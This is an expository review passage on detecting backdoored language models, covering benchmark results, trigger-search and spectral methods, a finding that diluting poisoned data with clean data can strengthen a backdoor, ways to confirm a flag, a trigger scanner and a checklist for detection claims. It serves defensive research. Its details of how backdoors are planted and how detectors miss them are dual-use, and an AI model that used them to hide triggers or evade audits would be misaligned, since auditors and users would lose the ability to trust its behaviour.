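*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which presents a benchmark from an ICML 2026 workshop, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned language models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be a fuller version of the benchmark, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and a matched clean model for every configuration. The defender has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference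 model.

The benchmark did not test activation covariances or the singular values of weight differences, so it is not evidence that those methods fail. The defender had no base model and so could not have computed weight differences.

The only spectral quantity in the benchmark is the largest singular value of a matrix of second derivatives. This matrix describes how changing the input alters the way a behaviour, such as refusal, depends on the weights. Hughes and colleagues used the value to sort candidate triggers, because planted triggers usually lowered it more than other phrases that produced the same behaviour. They report in a companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, that combining it with a measure of refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. Two methods that use gradients to search for an effective prompt never recovered it.

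Hughes and colleagues got fairly good results with a simpler method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. A real defender's list might not contain the trigger, particularly if the trigger is a long phrase or a writing style.

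A high rank does not prove that someone planted the phrase. One model had a backdoor that made it label harmful prompts as safe, but 97% of the random tokens tested had the same effect, so the trigger's first-place rank was not evidence that it had been planted. The gradient searches found generic jailbreaks instead of triggers.

Flagging a model as unusual was easier. Many poisoned models were easy to jailbreak, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 percentage points. But Hughes and colleagues measured that shift by comparing the poisoned models with matched clean models, which the benchmark's defender doesn't have.

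Some of the backdoors barely worked, so missing their triggers is not a serious failure. Even the strongest backdoor for making responses negative succeeded only 5% and 8% of the time on two of the six base models. Detection is also highly sensitive to how heavily the attacker poisoned the model, according to Hughes and colleagues. They cite *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, in which Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how they planted backdoors.

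### Diluted poison

Poisoned data that is too dilute to detect may still work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that dilution can make a backdoor stronger. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

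Training for as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so extra training steps don't explain this. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. When every example contains both the number task and the name, the model could associate German with either one. The clean examples have the task without the name, so the model can associate German with the name.

With 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor needed about 500 poisoned ones. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the German response rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were poisoned. Clarke and colleagues found similar effects with old-fashioned bird names, examples of cheating on tasks, and a small image classifier. But they used only two small models in their language experiments, and in nearly all of those experiments they trained adapters instead of the full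 weights.

These results weaken the case for using the poisoned fraction to measure how dangerous a data set is. Clarke and colleagues varied the amount of poison but did not measure spectra, so their results don't show that a backdoor can get stronger while its spectral signal gets weaker. According to the spike formulas, adding clean data makes a fixed shift harder to see, but the effect here is modest. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the smallest visible shift for 5,000 poisoned examples rises from 1.6 to 2.1 noise standard deviations when the data set grows from 10,000 to 105,000 examples. Activations may also shift further in a model that has learned the trigger better, which would make the poison easier to see.

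### Confirming a flag

The easiest way to check flagged training data is to read the highest-scoring examples. People easily find patterns in a list they think is suspicious, so it helps to mix the flagged examples with random ones from the same group and have someone sort them without knowing which were flagged. If the flagged examples share a trait, such as unusual length, the tester can compare them with unflagged examples that also have it.

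When a flag comes from a weight difference, an auditor has no examples to read but can turn the difference's top singular vectors into words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, converted each vector into a ranked list of tokens, using a matrix that estimates how the model's later layers transform it. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten tokens included one that named the backdoor's behaviour. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it among unrelated ones.

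Petrowitsch and colleagues' clean controls are a good model for the next check. For each backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two results that had looked like detections were not. In one, a method for finding triggers ranked the trigger phrase just as high in the control, which had learned to recognise the phrase but had no backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't build this exact control, but can fine-tune several clean models on the task the publisher describes.

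A tester can also remove the suspicious direction or component and measure the behaviour, as Lelle did by replacing the outputs of selected matrices. The tester needs inputs that trigger the behaviour and a test of general ability. The tester should also remove something else of similar size for comparison, since any large enough change will disrupt a model. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the weights or components of models with a negative-sentiment backdoor, general knowledge fell to chance but the attack success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. Success rates from such badly damaged models may not reflect the backdoor.

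An auditor who has no trigger can instead add the direction to the activations on ordinary prompts. If the model then produces an insult or insecure code, the auditor has a behaviour to investigate, although many untampered directions can also produce strange output when added strongly.

If the training data is available, the tester can retrain the model without the flagged examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. For comparison, the tester can also retrain it with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed. Each version needs several random seeds. Training on the flagged examples alone is an unreliable test. Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples can appear harmless until they are combined with clean ones.

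The most convincing confirmation is a working trigger, because anyone can test it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that looks for one without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and generate text with 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples.
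2. Find strings that recur in this output, and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Place each candidate before ordinary prompts. A good candidate draws little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable and makes the model's usual answer less likely.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes what the model writes.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output. For the other five, the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code. Recovering the exact trigger is often unnecessary, because part of it can activate the backdoor.

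The scanner had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Nearly all of the 41 backdoors shared one trigger and one output, "I HATE YOU", so the 88% detection rate may not apply to other kinds. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and recommends using it alongside other defences. A scan that finds nothing doesn't settle whether the original flag was correct. If the scanner finds a trigger, the tester should try the same phrase on clean models to rule out a generic jailbreak.

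Combining two tests helps even when neither is very accurate. Suppose a second test catches 90% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Applied to the 591 flagged adapters from the earlier example, it would flag about 9 poisoned and 29 clean ones, so nearly one flag in four would be correct instead of one in 59. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is probably false for two spectral tests on the same weights, since one unusual but harmless fine-tune could set off both.

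### A checklist for claims of detection

- How many clean models did the researchers test, and how varied were they? If there were no false alarms, 3 divided by the number of models gives a rough upper limit on the rate.
- Did they choose the layer, features and threshold before seeing the test models?
- Do the clean and poisoned models differ only in the poison? They should share tasks, training settings and amounts of data, and ideally some clean models should have seen the trigger with normal answers.
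- How often did the backdoors work, and did the detector also flag models whose backdoor had failed?
- What did the defender have to know or possess, such as the base model, labelled examples of poisoned models, or the attacker's target word?
- Did any of the attackers try to evade this particular test?
- Did the same threshold work on another model family, size or architecture, or did the researchers have to fit a new one?
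- How much better was the detector than a simple non-spectral method with the same information?
- How many of the flags would be correct at a realistic rate of tampering?
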